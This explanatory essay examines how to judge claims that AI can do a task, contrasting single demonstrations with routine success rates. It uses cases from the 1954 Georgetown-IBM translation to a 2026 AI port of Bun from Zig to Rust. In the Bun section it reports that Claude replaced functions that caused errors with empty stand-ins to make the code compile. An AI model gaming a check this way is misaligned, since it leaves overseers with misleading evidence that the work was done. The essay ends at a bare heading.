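# How to judge whether AI systems can do a task: single demonstrations and routine performance

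## What it means to say that AI can do a task

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some task, such as passing a bar exam, driving a car through fog, or proving a theorem. Companies make such claims when they sell products, regulators consider them when deciding which systems need oversight, and forecasters predict when they will become true. The evidence may be a demonstration, meaning one or a few reported successes where the number of attempts and the preparation may be unknown, or it may be a record of hundreds of ordinary, unselected cases. People say "AI can do this" on the basis of either kind of evidence, so anyone judging the claim, or writing resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened), needs to know which kind the speaker has in mind.

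### Four claims behind one sentence

"AI can do X" may mean that a system has done X once. It may mean that a system could do X if someone first gave it special instructions, tools or further training. It may mean that systems do X routinely, at a stated rate on ordinary cases, without being prepared for those cases. Or it may mean that people rely on systems for X and no longer do it themselves.

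An invented example shows how much these can differ. The task is to enter suppliers' invoices in a small firm's accounts by reading off the supplier, amount, tax and due date and booking the sum to the right account. Suppose all of the following are true on the same day in March. A software vendor has posted a video in which its system books a crumpled, handwritten invoice correctly. A consultant has spent three weeks fitting that system to the firm's largest supplier, and it now books 97 of that supplier's 100 invoices correctly. The firm's bookkeeper has bought the standard product, changed nothing, and given it the next 100 invoices in the order they arrived. It booked 71 correctly. Another firm has been paying its bills from the same product's entries since January without anyone checking them.

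AI has booked invoices once and can do so with preparation for one supplier, but it does not do so routinely if the firm's standard for routine work is 95 invoices in 100. Some people rely on it anyway. Reliance depends on the people as much as on the system, and they may rely on it more or less than its performance warrants. For example, a bookkeeper whose software gets 99 invoices in 100 right may still check every entry because the auditor insists. Routine performance does guarantee that a system has done the task at least once, but many bad arguments about AI capabilities wrongly infer routine performance from a single success.

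### Model, scaffold, attempt, success rate

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A large language model is trained on text to predict what comes next. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define such a model narrowly, as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. That function cannot write a sentence by itself, let alone book an invoice. Other software has to split the input into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities, pick a token and repeat the process. Commercial products also add instructions, content filters and tools for searching or running code, often where the user cannot see them. All this surrounding software is called the scaffold, or harness.

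Harding and Sharadin think it is largely a matter of convention whether a success is credited to the model or to the model plus its scaffold. Evaluators can sensibly count whatever they hold fixed across all their tests as part of the model, and whatever they vary as part of the test conditions. If the scaffold becomes very elaborate, Harding and Sharadin would call the whole assembly a new model. A capability claim should therefore name the system that did the task. In the example, the 97 invoices should be credited to the model running inside the consultant's software, and nobody has yet shown that the model could handle them elsewhere.

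An attempt is one run of a system at one case, from the moment it receives the case until it returns a result or stops. Since the software usually picks tokens partly at random, two attempts at the same invoice can end differently. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of all attempts under stated conditions, including attempts that crashed, ended in a refusal or were not filmed. The bookkeeper has a success rate of 71%. Viewers can't calculate a rate from the vendor's video because it shows one success but not the number of attempts.

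### Why a lucky success is not an ability

Philosophers were arguing about the word "can" long before anyone applied it to language models. In a much-used example from 1975, Anthony Kenny wrote that "a hopeless darts player may, once in a lifetime, hit the bull" and yet lack the ability to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Kenny was arguing against the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. In many systems of logic, whatever actually happens is possible. If ability worked the same way, anyone who did a thing would have the ability to do it, which is false of the darts player.

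In English, "can" is sometimes weaker than "is able to". Santorio observes in *Ability modals as causal modals* that we may say a first-time thrower "can" hit the bull's eye on this throw, since beginners are sometimes lucky, but that it sounds wrong to say on the same grounds that she "is able to". A headline with "can" in it may therefore be true in the weak sense that success is possible, while readers take it to mean that the system has the ability.

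The weak sense has some appeal, because a system that did a task seems to have been capable of doing it. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this appeal but answer that it relies on a different reading of "can", one about what the circumstances allowed. Some philosophers keep both readings and separate a simple ability, which anyone who rolls a six had, from an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute. She wants to know how the system will do on its next hundred attempts, and one success is little evidence of that.

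In Kenny's second example, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black from a pack, but he could not pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, a system that solves three of fifty hard problems on a list may well be able to solve some problem on any such list, yet be unable to solve one that somebody names in advance. A forecast that AI will solve some problem on a list is therefore about a different ability than a forecast that it will solve a particular one.

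Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to sink putts. A trained tennis player with no court or racquet nearby has what philosophers call the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. The claim that an AI system "could do it with the right tools" is often a claim of general ability in this sense. Romy Jaster's theory, a recent one included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, treats ability as something close to a success rate. On this theory, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The theory leaves open what proportion is sufficient and which situations are relevant, so a resolution criterion has to specify both.

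### Reliable success when the system is set to the task

Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to machine learning. They take no position on whether models are agents, since people also say that a particle detector is able to detect something. They start with a deliberately naive test, in which an evaluator gives the model one case and credits it with the ability if it succeeds. Their counterexample is an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will occasionally produce any correct answer that a language model can produce. Yet it has hardly any abilities, so one correct answer cannot be enough to show that a model has an ability.

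Testing many cases addresses the problem of luck, but two problems remain. The authors illustrate them with Kevin, who judges whether vases are genuine Ming or forgeries. In bad light, Kevin makes mistakes even though he has the skill. The wording of a prompt can similarly cause a language model to fail at a task it can do. Kevin may also get every vase right for the wrong reason. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or he may be sorting them by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

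Researchers have found that both shortcuts and memorisation can raise a model's test scores. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they designed to defeat the shortcuts. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

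On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" to add two numbers, in their sense, when addition explains its output better than any rival explanation does. Evaluators can check this by changing the input. The answer should change when 23 plus 34 becomes 24 plus 34, but not when "23 + 34" is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gives the right sum for 23 and 34 but fails the check when the numbers change. To apply the full account, evaluators run many cases under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task, and see whether the model reliably succeeded on the rest under any one set.

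This account describes a model's latent abilities well, but it is too generous as a criterion for routine performance. Because one favourable set of conditions is enough, a model may count as capable even if ordinary users never hit on those conditions. Finding them is called elicitation, and a capability that appears only after a lot of it belongs with "could do it if someone prepared it". Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower notion, ability in a particular deployment, where the evaluator takes the cases and conditions from actual use. This notion can also be easier to satisfy. Kevin, for example, could earn an honest living at an auction house where he had seen every vase before, without any general skill at spotting forgeries.

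Discarding the cases a model doesn't "try" is also generous. Suppose a model refuses 60 requests out of 100 and gets 38 of the remaining 40 right. It succeeds on 95% of the cases it "tries", but the person who needed 100 pieces of work has only 38. Harding and Sharadin advise wariness where a model "tries" on only a narrow range of cases, and suggest reporting how often it does. A success rate for routine performance has to be calculated over all requests, including those the model refuses.

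### Definitions with a number in them

Machine-learning researchers sometimes need a definition they can compute. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied how to carry a skill from one language model to another without retraining, say that a capability is present when

average of m(M; q, p) over queries q and prompts p ≥ τ

Here M is the model, q is a case from a stated range, p is one of a range of prompts for that case, m is the score on that case with that prompt, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The average score must be clearly above τ and stay there when the wording changes slightly. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if only training can supply it.

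The formal definition averages a model's success over many prompts, while Harding and Sharadin's account can be met with a single prompt. Suppose a model scores 95% with one carefully built prompt and 20% with each of nine ordinary ones. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the best prompt is enough to make the model capable, provided that the success is not a coincidence. On the formal definition with τ at 50%, the model lacks the capability because its average is 27.5%. The average is the better guide for a claim about ordinary use, as long as the prompts tested resemble what people type.

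An experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues shows how much the conditions matter. They took Qwen1.5-7B, a small open model, and added to its internal activity a pattern extracted from a larger related model. The small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems called MATH rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, without training or any instruction to reason step by step. Its own parameters did not change, so some of the ability was already latent in it. Whether 20.1% amounts to being able to do the mathematics depends on τ, which the definition leaves the user to choose.

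*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability with numerical thresholds, applied to each problem separately. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, and it counts as incapable of that problem. A model with a success rate of 12.5% or more counts as capable, and anything in between is transitional. At 12.5%, eight attempts produce one success on average, which is meant to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses".

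A 12.5% success rate would be an absurdly low standard for a bookkeeper. It is a modest bar even when eight attempts are allowed, since the chance that at least one succeeds (known as pass@8) is only about 66%. It makes sense for the problems Wang and colleagues study, where a program can check each answer and wrong answers do little harm. Without such a checker, the user receives seven wrong answers for every right one and has to work out which one is right.

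Their arithmetic also explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem in about 0.24% of attempts, which is well within the incapable range. At 70% per step, it solves nearly 17% and counts as capable. Someone who looked only for complete solutions would have seen few or none during most of that improvement.

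Average performance can hide whether a system's failures are predictable, even when the threshold set for it is sensible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5% across roads that differ in fog and in bends. One system's failures are closely tied to the bends, so a passenger who knows the route can tell beforehand whether to get in. Another's are tied to the fog, and the failures of two others show no simple pattern. A criterion based only on the average would treat all six alike, though a passenger could plan around the failures of some and not of others.

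### Too soon and too late

A criterion for "AI can do X" is too lenient if a system can meet it through a fluke, a memorised answer or a case that someone spent weeks preparing. It is too strict if it demands a perfection that competent people do not reach either, because the question can then remain open after systems have been doing the task in ordinary offices for a year. Users face a version of the same problem. In one example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, students want neither to over-rely on a homework chatbot nor to under-rely on it, and they try to learn where it makes errors.

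Requiring more successes makes a test less likely to pass an unreliable system but more likely to fail a reliable one. If a criterion requires at least one success in 20 independent attempts, a system with a true success rate of 10% will pass about 88% of the time. If it requires 20 out of 20, a system that succeeds 95% of the time will fail about 64% of the time. Running more attempts, on cases that nobody hand-picked, can reduce both errors, but it takes money and labor.

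A criterion that is too loose or too strict harms both forecasters and the people who use their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a low probability to AI routinely booking invoices by the end of next year, and the question resolves "yes" because of a vendor's demonstration video. She was right about what offices would be doing, but she is scored as wrong. She may then correct a judgement that needed no correction, while readers of the forecast start planning for a change that has not come. If the criterion is impossibly strict, the question does not resolve "yes" even after the change has come. A colleague who foresaw the change loses points, and a firm that waited for the question to resolve before retraining its staff has waited too long.

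The two errors are seldom equally serious. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which a model does it may be cause for concern, so even very low reliability matters. A firm that pays its bills from a system's entries without checking them needs far higher reliability, because every wrong entry may send money to the wrong place.

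## What a single impressive result shows

The vendor's video of one handwritten invoice being booked correctly proves that the system's success rate under the conditions of the video is above zero. That refutes the claim that no such system could ever do the task. Occasionally, one success is enough. For example, a valid proof of an open mathematical problem stands no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

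A single success shows that a system's success rate is above zero, but the rate could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs to know how many attempts the vendor made, how many other tasks it tried and dropped, how much people helped during the run, and what they had prepared beforehand. Announcements often omit these details.

### How selection weakens the evidence

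Suppose the vendor has one of two systems that look alike from the outside. One books handwritten invoices correctly 1% of the time, the other 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how much the video helps a viewer tell which system the vendor has. It is the probability of seeing the video if the vendor has the 80% system, divided by the probability of seeing it if the vendor has the 1% system.

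If the vendor announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80 to 1. Now suppose the vendor makes 300 attempts and publishes only a success. A video will appear whenever at least one attempt succeeds, and for the 1% system the probability of that is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

For the 80% system it is practically 1. The ratio falls to about 1.05 to 1, so the video hardly helps the viewer.

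| Attempts behind the video | Chance that the 1% system succeeds at least once | Chance that the 80% system does | Ratio in favour of the 80% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 80 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | nearly 100% | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 300 | 95% | nearly 100% | 1.05 to 1 |

A system that rarely succeeds can still produce an impressive public result without anyone lying. Three hundred customers may each try the product once, and the one who gets a good result posts it. Or a team may try 300 different tasks, with a 1% chance of success on each, and announce whichever one worked.

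The viewer would learn more if the vendor disclosed the failed attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding exactly once in 300 attempts. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, that chance is so small that the viewer could rule out an 80% success rate.

This arithmetic applies only if the system was tried on ordinary cases. If someone picks cases that suit the system, or builds it specifically for the cases it will be shown on, even a long run of successes may be very weak evidence that it can handle ordinary ones. This happened at one of the best-known demonstrations in computing history.

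### The Georgetown-IBM translations of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that the system had only 250 words so far, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store.

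In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary held about 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules used code numbers attached to neighbouring entries to choose between the equivalents or swap the order of words. For example, the Russian root "ugl" can mean coal or angle. The program printed "coal" for "uglya" and "angle" for "ugla" because the linguist Paul Garvin had coded the endings that way.

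IBM's press release mentioned more than sixty sentences. None was a question, none contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so inserting them is hard for any translation program. Garvin largely avoided this problem by choosing sentences that needed very few.

Members of the Georgetown group later denied rigging the experiment, since the program did run and produce the translations. Hutchins accepts this only for the sentences about chemistry. Most of those followed a few patterns, such as "X is produced from Y", so with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated more of the same kind. The researchers had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers preferred to quote. Sixty successes on sentences like these are almost no evidence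 of the success rate on a page of ordinary Russian.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, but he forecast that computer translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". The Central Intelligence Agency then gave Georgetown, through the National Science Foundation, some $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

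In 1966 ALPAC, a committee appointed by the funders, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". One of its arguments was that recent Georgetown output needed heavy editing, while the sentences in the 1954 demonstration had needed none. Hutchins objects that the committee was comparing real texts with sentences the researchers had picked for the program. The demonstration misled people into thinking first that translation was nearly solved, and later that systems had got worse.

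Hutchins also describes a worse case. In 1961, a company founded by a former member of the Georgetown project showed excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda at a conference in Teddington, England. The demonstrators refused every request to try another Russian text, although a few minutes with a different newspaper could have shown whether the system worked on text they had not chosen.

### The fallacy of the first step

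Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, called Dostert's kind of reasoning the "fallacy of the first step." Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes the fallacy as seeing a computer do something badly that it could not do at all before, and concluding that it will do it well given time and patience. Bar-Hillel thought that getting a computer to do something badly was usually much easier than getting it from there to doing it correctly.

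Bar-Hillel used chess as an example. A program that plays its first six or seven moves well may still play the rest badly. In 1967, at a symposium where he was about to make this point, he heard that Richard Greenblatt of MIT had written a program as good as a talented player with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT to play the program. It replied within a second or so, always with a standard move, until Bar-Hillel got bored and on the tenth move played something no expert would recommend. The program ran for a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

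The game was a good test because Bar-Hillel, not the programmer, chose the position. But it was a single game, so it showed that the program could fail badly outside the standard openings, not how often it did.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. He argues that early success is no valid basis for predicting final success, because there may be a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed. He then makes a much stronger claim, that there is no reason to think AI research is making progress towards AI, or that AI is possible at all. The fallacy doesn't support this claim, because if a first step is a poor guide to the distance remaining, it can't show that the distance is long either. Computers later beat the world chess champion, and people now use machine translation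 every day, as Dostert predicted, though he was badly wrong about the date.

### Racter and the trouble with "firsts"

Forecasters often try to make a vague question precise by asking when an AI will first do something. Steve Newman, a software engineer, shows how this can go wrong in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. If the milestone is the first published work of fiction by an AI, a program called Racter reached it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations. In one passage, a jackal watches a crow "happily and sloppily", and the narrator wonders whether it will eat the bird.

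Racter was a simple program built for this one purpose and had none of the abilities people expect of an author. Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it. Readers saw only the printed passages, so the book alone doesn't show how often the program succeeded, even at writing single paragraphs. Scoring forecasts by this milestone would have unfairly penalised a cautious forecaster, just as scoring them by the vendor's video did in the invoice example.

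Newman concludes that a "first" can result from a fluke or loose wording. He gives the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, as another example. Programs "passed" it as early as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. For his own milestone about scientific discoveries, he therefore excludes results that count as publishable only because an AI produced them, results from special-purpose systems, and results that look unlikely to generalise. These exclusions would have ruled out Racter, but Newman acknowledges that the first few discoveries could still be lucky in some way that nobody has spotted.

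### Eleven days in May 2026

Some single successes are far harder to dismiss. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents (models whose scaffold lets them act on files and run commands) translated a large program from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner had written the first version himself in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust catches many of those mistakes before the program runs.

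Bun's original code had 535,496 lines of Zig. Anthropic's model Claude translated them into Rust in 11 days, using about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that assign jobs to many copies of the model. Up to 64 copies ran at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. By the end, the Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests on all six platforms that Sumner's team checked.

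Sumner is open about how much he did himself. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. He had a workflow produce a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Then he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, copies of Claude began disrupting one another's work after about two minutes, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions again. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the loops.

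The port happened, and outsiders can check much of it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 6,755 recorded changes and about a million lines of Rust. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Luck can't explain the result the way it can explain a dart hitting the bull's eye, because the tests make more than a million separate checks on some platforms.

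So in May 2026 this model, in this scaffold, could port this program under the supervision of the person who knew it best. "AI can port large programs" is a much broader claim, and the Bun project had several advantages that other projects may lack. The most important was probably its tests, which were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could use them unchanged on the Rust version and Claude could keep correcting the code until it passed. Even so, 19 known faults got through and had to be fixed later. In one, Rust left out code that Zig would have run, and a feature for web developers stopped working properly. A port of a program with fewer tests would presumably contain more such faults.

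The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard rates, not counting Sumner's time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody did the work by hand for comparison. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He discloses this at the top of his post. Anthropic has scheduled his talk about the port at one of its own events, so the company has a commercial interest in the story. Sumner fairly describes the port as "the bleeding edge of what's possible today", which is far from claiming that AI systems can do such work routinely.

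Devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that on 9 May Sumner said publicly that 99.8% of the tests passed and that there was "a very high chance" he would throw the code away, so people would have heard about a failure after that date. But most of the work had already succeeded by then, and Sumner's post doesn't give the number of other large ports that people started with the same model and gave up.

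Anyone making the general claim would need to choose a set of programs before work starts and report the result for each one. The set should include programs with few tests, and the supervisors should include engineers who didn't write the original. The report should give the hours of human work, the cost, and the faults that users found in the following months. It also helps to check the first-hand account. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the number of compiler errors Claude had to fix at about 1,600, while Sumner's own figure is about 16,000.

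### When a first success is strong evidence

People should still change their minds a good deal after a first success if the team named the task beforehand, made one attempt in public, and succeeded at something most informed people had thought out of reach.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 5% chance that a new system succeeds in 80% of attempts and a 95% chance that it succeeds in only 1%. If it succeeds in a single attempt announced in advance, she should raise her probability that it is the stronger system to about 81%. If the task was so hard that the weaker system would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, she should raise it to about 98%. But if the weaker system's success rate is 1% and the success was picked from 300 unreported attempts, her probability should rise only from 5% to 5.2%.

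The announced success separates a hopeless system from a competent one, but it barely helps to separate a competent system from a dependable one. It favours a system that succeeds 80% of the time over one that succeeds 40% of the time by only 2 to 1, and a 99% system over an 80% system by about 1.2 to 1. The difference between 80% and 99% matters a great deal to a buyer of bookkeeping software, and showing it takes more than one success, preferably on different kinds of case. Newman similarly writes in Second Thoughts that he would treat several scientific discoveries across a variety of fields as strong evidence of an important new level of ability.

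The Bun port partly meets these conditions. Sumner writes that at first he didn't expect it to work, and he estimates the job would have taken a small team a year. But he reported that expectation afterwards, and he restarted and repaired the process many times. The port is good evidence that closely supervised agents can now finish some very large programming jobs, but weak evidence about how often they would.

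### Questions to put to an announcement

- How many attempts did anyone make at this task, and what other tasks did they try?
- Did they name the task before they started, and would the public have heard about a failure?
- Who chose the cases, and may an outsider bring a new one?
- What did people write, build or train specially for this task?
- What did people do while the system was running, and what did they correct afterwards?
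- Who or what decided that the result was a success, and which faults could that check miss?
- Would the result be worth anything if a person had produced it?
- What did it cost, and can an ordinary customer use the same system?
- What does the person reporting it stand to gain, and how much have outsiders checked?

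## Stating the task, the conditions and the standard of success

Readers can question an announcement's task, conditions and standard of success after it appears, but whoever writes a resolution criterion has to specify them before anyone tries the task. The wording is good enough if two judges working separately from the same evidence would reach the same verdict. "AI can book a small firm's invoices" fails that test because one judge could accept the vendor's video and another could require a year of clean audits, without either misreading the sentence.

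### What a criterion has to specify

The writer should first define what counts as a case and how the test cases will be chosen. For invoices, the rule might be the next 100 to arrive, in any format, at each of 20 small firms that signed up beforehand. Without such a rule, whoever runs the test can choose cases that suit the system, as Garvin did with his Russian sentences in 1954.

It also matters whether a question asks about tasks or whole occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't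 know what explains the gap. The wording may explain it, though the two sets of questions also differed in smaller ways.

The writer should next state the quality required. An invoice entry, for example, might succeed only if the supplier, amount, tax, due date and account are all right. If the criterion requires only "correct" entries, one judge will pass an entry with the wrong due date and another will fail it. The writer should also name the judge, list the evidence the judge may use, and add a rule for disagreements, because otherwise the public will usually hear the vendor's verdict first.

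If the standard is "as well as a person", the writer has to say which person, because judges left to choose for themselves will choose differently. A trainee, the firm's own bookkeeper and a senior accountant make different numbers of mistakes, and each makes more when rushed. A fixed error rate avoids this problem, but it is still worth giving some people the same test to find out whether competent people can meet that rate.

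The budget should cover money and time for each case, including failed attempts. Without a limit, a system could pass even if it took six hours and $40 of computing per invoice, and no firm would use it. Help includes special instructions and tools, answers to the system's questions during the run, and corrections afterwards. If the criterion doesn't limit help, one judge will count the 97 invoices that the consultant's version booked correctly and another will reject them.

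Finally, the writer has to decide which systems count. A question about what offices can buy should not resolve "yes" because of an unreleased prototype. If the task has several parts, the writer also has to decide whether one system must do them all.

### What existing criteria require

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about when particular tasks will become "feasible". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines a task as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year" if the lab chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Grace and colleagues used the same definition in their 2023 survey.

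This is a very weak requirement. The system doesn't have to exist, and a lab may build it for that one task. The requirement is also hard to check, because a judge has to guess what a lab could have done with a year it spent on something else.

Some task descriptions are much more demanding. One task is to "routinely and autonomously prove" theorems that top journals would publish, and another is to solve a single problem from a list of famous unsolved ones. A third is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Under the definition of "feasible", the question for the first task is when a lab could, within a year, build a system that would prove such theorems routinely. Respondents had to decide for themselves how often counts as "routinely".

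Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a stricter rule about which systems count. An early version of its *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a "single unified software system" to pass a Turing test reliably, score 90% on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, match the 75th percentile of students on a mathematics exam, and learn a difficult video game. "Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. Without this rule, a developer could put four special-purpose programs behind one menu and claim to have built a general system.

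The two test scores are success rates over many test items, so those conditions require something close to routine performance on exams. But the question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers, without any demonstration. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

The site opened a harder version, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), in August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces part of its criteria as they stood in March 2026. The system must "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, but "a single demonstration" is enough to show that it does. A system that passes one such test in ten could therefore meet a condition meant to require reliability. One demonstration is also enough for the robotics condition, assembling a model car from instructions.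 The exam condition does set a rate, requiring 90% average accuracy on a large set of questions.

The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage left more to their judges in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, where they bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if a panel decides they can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it decides they can't. The tasks include writing short biographies without obvious invented facts, and screenplays good enough for an Oscar.

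Unless the panel decides otherwise, a system can meet the bet's "can perform" standard by succeeding once. One reader objected that this leaves out repeatability, since a system might produce one legal brief without invented facts by a fluke. Marcus and Brundage gave the judges broad discretion, which lets a sensible panel ask for repeated successes but makes the verdict harder to forecast. Another reader proposed that a system do all the work of a company's IT staff for a month without human help, which is much closer to routine performance. The system would have to handle whatever requests came in that month, so nobody could pick out the easy ones.

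Some criteria state a rate. One forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* concerns a system that must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of the cases people find ambiguous. Separate rates make sense because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. Someone still has to decide which violations are blatant, preferably before seeing the system's answers.

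### Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In August she scored them early on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | Task she thought about 80% likely | Her verdict in August | Task she thought about 20% likely | Her verdict in August |
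|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close, not met | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not met |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not met |
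| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad prediction was easy to score. Other people set the problems and the date, and several systems got full marks, so nobody had to decide which problem was hardest. The prediction required only one success by one system, which shows that a test of whether something is possible can be precise.

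The birthday party was for about 20 guests. The AI had to find a date, send invitations, keep track of replies, and order suitable food, a cake and decorations within a budget. Fable thought someone had probably already done this with AI without publishing it, and Sol thought this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but she also thought agents might manage a whole party if someone worked harder on the scaffold and spent more on computing than a child's party would justify. She marked the prediction unclear.

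In a footnote to the January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had already said that in ambiguous cases the AI could spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same job. That limits the computing bill but not the hours someone spends building the scaffold. No one had committed to running the test, either. For predictions that were hard to test, she planned to rely on friends who understand current AI well, but they can disagree, as Fable and Sol did.

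The prediction about a visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and makes choices, was hard to judge because it limited human help. Cotra had set a clever standard of quality, the worst visual novels on the games shop Steam that still work and have at least dozens of buyers. Steam already had games whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made, but the prediction allowed only a one-paragraph prompt, and Cotra suspected that most of those makers had done a good deal more. She thought a good general-purpose scaffold could probably meet her strict conditions, but nobody tested this, so the verdict "probably met" is partly a guess.

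Cotra's mathematics prediction combined two tasks, because the AI had to produce a proof and write it up from scratch as a paper that "could get published" in a top venue. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal checking programs had verified. When Cotra announced that her prediction had been beaten, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and felt the prediction had been "beaten in spirit". Separate predictions for the proof and the paper would have let her score the proof without arguing about the paper.

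By mid-August, AI had done two, three or four of the five easier tasks, depending on how one counts the party and the visual novel. Cotra had expected about four by the end of December. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics does seem faster than she predicted, but the 30% to 50% figure depends heavily on a few judgement calls.

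### The 2016 survey's 32 tasks

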